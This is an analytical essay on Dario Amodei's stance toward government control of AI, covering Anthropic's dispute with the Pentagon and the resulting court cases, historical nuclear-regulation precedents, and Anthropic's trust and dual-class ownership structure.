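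The gap between these timetables isn't evidence of insincerity, because a chief executive who sincerely wanted governments in charge and expected powerful AI in 2027 would face the same gap. Congress deserves much of the blame. State legislatures have moved faster, and SB 53 went from introduction to the governor's signature in under nine months.

But Amodei has widened the gap. He believes Congress can take several years to act and that AI may need only one or two to become overwhelmingly powerful. Anyone who believes both should ask for laws before the danger is obvious, yet he has repeatedly waited for evidence. He asked only for transparency until Mythos appeared, and he asked for speed limits only after AI had begun to accelerate its own development. He admitted in June that early government action was "at least a year out of step" with the technology. His fear of badly aimed laws is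 reasonable, but a legislature can give officials a power early and allow them to use it only when later evidence justifies it. The waiting period he now proposes would work much like that.

Anthropic also controls how fast it builds its own models. It can't make Congress work faster, but it could have kept its promise to pause. The gap therefore comes partly from slow legislatures and partly from Anthropic's decisions, which Amodei may have made in good faith. The "nice-to-have" charge is unfair to his campaign for national regulation. It is fairer when applied to government control over whether Anthropic keeps going, because he has never made that control a condition of the company's work.

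### Who decides whether

Lovely also claims that nothing Amodei has said about democratic governance "addresses this fundamental objection" about whether to build AI at all. At the time, Amodei's main answer was still that nobody could stop the technology, which doesn't settle who has the right to decide whether to build it. He had come closest to addressing the objection in September, when he wrote that recursive self-improvement should go ahead "very carefully, if at all".

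Amodei also used the word "whether" in his November essay, though he didn't mention Lovely. He recalled the "basic, haunting question of whether to work in the field at all", and said that because people's choices affect how large the risks are, the question was "not just *whether* to build AI, but also *how*". He called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and added that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely.

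That "we" is Anthropic, since Amodei was describing how he and his colleagues had made up their minds and what would change them. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the central premise, that careful work can make the risks very small, without really arguing for it. Even a good argument for it should still be put to voters, who might weigh cures against jobs differently. Amodei's other reason, that a pause is infeasible, is hard to reconcile with his new proposals. A government that can block training can impose a pause at home, even if it can't impose one on China.

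A power to slow or stop AI would answer part of Lovely's objection. Under the November principles, officials answerable to elected leaders could refuse permission to train a model, and Congress could set the thresholds low enough to keep anything like AGI from being built. This makes it a public decision whether future models are built.

Amodei's proposals would block a model only on grounds of safety and security, and the main thing they lack is a way to refuse one for other reasons. A perfectly safe AI that could do everybody's job, which is what Lovely asked about on X, would pass every test. Amodei does want to slow job losses with measures such as wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, but those would apply after companies had built the AI.

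Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 covered both questions. A company that wanted to build a reactor first needed the government to decide that the project was in line with "the overall good of society", and parliament could overturn that decision. Safety regulators also examined the plans, but a reactor could be safe and still be rejected. Parliament refused a new reactor in 1993 by 107 votes to 90, then approved one in 2002 by 107 to 92. None of the five principles, as Parekh summarizes them, includes a similar vote, but Congress could add one to Amodei's waiting period, so that a company would need Congress's approval before letting AI build its own successors.

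## Who has the final say, companies or governments

A vote in Congress would achieve little if Anthropic could ignore it. Lovely suspects that Amodei would want to ignore such a vote, since Lovely sees "no world" in which Amodei would be fully subordinate to any government or combination of governments. But Amodei has spoken quite differently about answering to one government than about answering to several.

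### The exchange with Jo Ling Kent

The main evidence is the interview that CBS broadcast on *Face the Nation* on 13 September 2026. When Kent asked about giving up "the technology", Amodei spoke of "the right combination of governments". When Kent then asked about handing over "this company", Amodei retreated to oversight, or joint governance, by elected governments.

Amodei's retreat looks worse in summary than in the full exchange, because Kent had changed the question. A government can control a technology without owning the company that makes it, as drug regulators do, so a person could sincerely say yes to her first question and hesitate over the second. Amodei still retreated, because oversight is much less than giving something up and he didn't go back to his first answer. The News International's *Dario Amodei reveals who he would trust with control over AI* (2026) reported that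 he also thought an AI kill switch could be viable. A kill switch held by a government would make AI companies truly subordinate to it.

The word "right" also needs explaining, because somebody has to decide which governments belong in the combination. In that sentence Amodei decided, and he limited it to democratically elected ones. That is reasonable, but an American company can't choose whose laws it must follow. Unless the United States joined the combination, Anthropic would have to follow American law whatever the members decided.

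Amodei had reason to worry about the US government in particular. Kent had also interviewed him in February, hours after Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, declared Anthropic a risk to national security, and the company was still fighting that decision in court in September. *An interview with Dario Amodei* reports that soon after Hegseth's announcement, Amodei said AI was too powerful for either private firms or governments to control fully. In June he told Bloomberg that companies and governments had to work together to prevent corruption, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*.

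Lovely is right about a single government, and he hardly needed to infer it. Amodei thinks no government should fully control AI, so he won't want his company to be fully subordinate to one. The charge about a combination of governments goes beyond the evidence, since no such combination has ever made Amodei an offer.

### A private atomic bomb

Lovely compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who develops nuclear weapons first and is merely open to governments having a say in their use. The American government built the first bombs itself through the Manhattan Project. Private companies did much of the work, but on the Army's terms. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and left the patents to the government. On this project DuPont was more or less fully subordinate to the government, and Anthropic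 is far from that.

The comparison is strongest on ownership. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian commission appointed by the president, with the Senate's consent, owned all fissionable material and nearly every plant that could make it. Nobody could patent an atomic weapon, and information about how to build one was secret even if a private citizen had worked it out alone. An entrepreneur who had a bomb would have been a criminal, even if he was willing to take suggestions. In the remark that Rupar posted, Amodei himself called it "very strange" that a private company is building AI. If he is also right that powerful AI could be the gravest security threat in a century, the Act gave Congress a good precedent for not leaving it under his control.

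The comparison with the Manhattan Project is much weaker as an argument for democracy. The Army hid most of the project's money in its general budget, and congressional leaders didn't learn what it was for until 1944. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wasteful war spending, asked about the project's secret plants, but the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman got a full briefing in April 1945, about two weeks after he became president, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan that August.

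The government had the final say over the bomb, without any say from the public. The secrecy had wartime reasons, but the real project fails Lovely's test of asking the public first as badly as his imaginary entrepreneur does. Anyone who wants the state to take over AI would still have to explain how voters would control the state, particularly if officials classified the work.

Congress relaxed the monopoly in 1954 with a new Atomic Energy Act, which let companies own and operate reactors if the commission licensed them. The government remained the sole owner of nuclear weapons, and of reactor fuel until 1964. This licensing system is the closest precedent for what Amodei wants. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* that he has asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous AI systems. A licensed company makes its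 own plans and keeps its profits, but the regulator can refuse it permission to operate. Amodei has therefore offered more than Lovely's phrase "merely open" suggests.

But he has offered it while continuing to build AI models. In 1953, a company that wanted its own reactor had to wait for Congress to change the law, whereas Anthropic can train its next model while Congress considers whether to require a license. Anthropic loses nothing if Congress doesn't act.

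The 1954 compromise would also be hard to copy for AI. A power reactor can't explode like a bomb, so Congress could license reactors and keep a government monopoly on bombs. But the same model might both design a drug and plan a cyberattack. Congress would have to divide models by what they can do, and a model can turn out to have abilities that nobody tested for.

The government also started with almost all the material and knowledge needed for a bomb. AI grew out of published research and private investment, so a state monopoly now would mean taking property from several companies and many shareholders. That would be expensive and bitterly unpopular with investors, though the law allows it if the government pays.

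Amodei said in June that the most powerful AI systems might soon resemble nuclear materials that can be made into weapons. Under the 1954 rules, the government owned such materials even when a private company was using them. Amodei hasn't said that the government should also own the most powerful versions of Claude.

### The Pentagon and Claude

Anthropic worked closely with the military before the two fell out. It signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude ran on classified networks. Amodei told Kent in February that Anthropic was the first AI company to put its models on the classified cloud and to make custom versions for national security, according to CBS News.

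In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow any lawful use. Anthropic would not drop two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pentagon officials replied that they had no intention of using AI for either, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They objected to a supplier setting limits on the armed forces beyond those in the law. Anthropic thought the legal wording in the officials' last compromise would let the Pentagon set the two exceptions aside whenever it liked.

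On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would either cut Anthropic off and label it a "supply chain risk", or use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force it to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms. Amodei refused. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He also wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

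That Friday, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label, which no American company was known to have received before. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’*, reported that Amodei still refused to change his position. He did offer to keep supplying the Pentagon until a competitor could take over. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night.

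The label did more damage than the loss of the contract, which was worth less than 1% of the revenue Anthropic has reported for 2026. Hegseth first said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Microsoft's lawyers soon read the formal order more narrowly, and Microsoft said that all its customers except the Pentagon could keep using Claude.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers sabotage by "any person", which makes it easier to use against an American company. The cases ended differently. Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found in August that the designation under the first law was unlawful. In March, she had called it an "Orwellian notion" to brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with the government.

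Anthropic lost the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in the D.C. Circuit on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 law on supply chain security. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label. Judge Neomi Rao agreed with Katsas, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Outsiders had filed 15 briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the government. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google, with each group filing its own brief.

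Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that the ruling upholds limits on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. Contractors can still use Claude for other customers. The judges delayed the ruling's effect, and Anthropic said it was considering further review. As of early December there was no news of a later ruling.

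Whatever happens in court, the Pentagon no longer depends on Claude. It announced in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from Maven, the system that the software company Palantir runs for analyzing military intelligence. Anthropic's relations with the White House seem to have survived, though. A photograph in Castro's article shows Amodei standing outside the West Wing four days after the ruling, as Trump spoke to reporters following a meeting with AI executives.

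### A veto or a refusal to sell

Critics of Anthropic can describe this as an unelected executive trying to overrule an elected government. The president appoints the defense secretary, and voters can replace the president, but they can't vote out Amodei, who has admitted that no one elected him. Congress and the courts had already decided what the military may lawfully do, and Anthropic wanted to forbid more, although a company that sells the air force a bomber doesn't get to approve the targets. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, gives the practical argument that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

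Amodei's explanation makes this criticism harder to answer. He told Kent in February that the law had not caught up with AI. For example, the government can legally buy large amounts of data about Americans from private companies, and AI could now turn it into a profile of almost everyone. So at least one of his limits covered conduct that elected legislators had not prohibited. When Kent asked why a private company should have more say than the Pentagon, Amodei answered that companies in a free market can sell different products on different principles, and that in the long run the decision belonged to Congress. Until Congress acts, that leaves Anthropic to set limits that the law does not.

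Anthropic's defenders see the company as a supplier that declined to help a government escape democratic limits. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* shows that Amodei held this view before Hegseth threatened him. He ruled out domestic mass surveillance in his January essay and wanted new laws to protect civil liberties, perhaps even a constitutional amendment. Elections don't protect people well against a government that can watch all its opponents at once.

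A defense secretary doesn't speak for the whole of an elected government. In 1952, during the Korean War, Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress. No law passed by Congress obliged Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's contract terms. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which might have obliged it to, but he didn't. Anthropic responded to the label by going to court, asking another branch of the same government to decide.

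The defenders have the better account of what happened in February. Anthropic refused to sell something, and the Pentagon found another seller within hours. The military lost a supplier it liked and some months of work, but Anthropic didn't prevent it from adopting any policy. The punishment is also harder to defend than the decision to stop buying. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group, warns that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors with more uncertainty.

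This defense depends on the military having another seller. If only Anthropic had a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", its refusal would in practice be a veto over what the American military could do. Lovely thinks Anthropic is the closest to building one. The critics' description will therefore become more apt as the company succeeds, even if Amodei's principles never change.

Amodei's two exceptions have different grounds. His objection to autonomous weapons is partly technical, since he thinks today's AI is too unreliable to fire without a person involved. Manufacturers often give such warnings, and a sensible customer listens. His objection to surveillance is political and covers only surveillance within the United States. He considers the same tools legitimate against autocracies abroad, whose citizens have no vote in Washington and no influence at Anthropic. The Decoder adds that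 American immigration authorities track down migrants with software from Palantir, one of Anthropic's partners, which neither exception covers.

The dispute doesn't really test Lovely's charge, because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to do more for it, while Lovely is asking whether Amodei would obey a government that wanted the company to do less. TweakTown mentions a US ban on exporting Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which is the closest thing to such an order. The ban limits where the company can sell its strongest AI but not whether it can build more. Someone who refuses to spy for the government may or may not obey an order to close a laboratory, and nobody has yet given Amodei that order.

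### Who can overrule Amodei

Lovely, citing the South Korean newspaper Seoul Economic Daily, says Amodei sat at the G7 leaders' table in June. Even if the seating was as Lovely describes, it is poor evidence of power, because G7 hosts often invite guests to sit with the leaders. Pope Francis joined them in Italy in 2024 to talk about AI, and the heads of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund have regularly attended. Guests can make their case, but they don't vote on laws or command armies.

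Anthropic's ownership documents are a better guide to Amodei's power. The company's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, leaves public shareholders with almost no control, as Fortune reported that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Who | What they control | How their power can end |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of a majority of the board | It has no end date, but amendments could change or remove it |
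| The seven co-founders, through a holding company | 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else | Fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days |
| All other shareholders | The remaining votes | They sell their shares |

The trust is a small group of outsiders whom Anthropic first appointed in 2023 to keep the company to its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, so they don't gain from a rising share price the way Amodei does. According to TweakTown, Amodei told Bloomberg in June that the trust could remove directors and even him as chief executive. He therefore has people above him, which Lovely doesn't mention.

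It is less clear how easily the trustees could use their power to remove Amodei. OpenAI's board had similar power over Sam Altman and fired him in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Anthropic's trustees would have to expect the same kind of resistance, at a company whose employees now own very valuable shares.

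The trustees are also closer to the company than the word "outsiders" suggests. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, became a trustee in January 2026 and now works for Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. That may not be improper, but a trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to offend its chief executive.

The founders hold their 50.1% of the vote through a single share, so their voting power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that power. Amodei is one of seven founders, and being chief executive wouldn't let him outvote the other six. The founders' control could also continue for years after he left.

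None of these people answers to the public. Anthropic set up the trust so that the trustees would choose their own successors. The founders answer to one another and to the law. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' profits. But under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to do so. For a listed company, a stake worth $2 million is enough.

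This arrangement has advantages. Shareholders who want more Pentagon contracts can't vote out the directors who support the two exceptions, and impatient investors can't easily force the company to drop a safety delay. In an ordinary listed company, Amodei might have found it much harder to refuse Hegseth. But protection from investors doesn't make a company accountable to voters, and the people it protects have to be trustworthy for decades.

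Governments sometimes have a formal say in how important companies are run. The German state of Lower Saxony holds 20% of the votes at Volkswagen, enough to block major decisions, and appoints two members of its supervisory board. In 2025 the American government took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in Anthropic could let the president veto the training of new models. That would give one president the kind of power Amodei fears, unless Congress or several governments had to agree to each veto.

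If the right combination of governments ever asked for Anthropic, Amodei couldn't agree on his own. A sale of the company would need the approval of the board, most of whose members the trust elects. It would presumably also need a majority of the shareholders' votes, which seven people hold.
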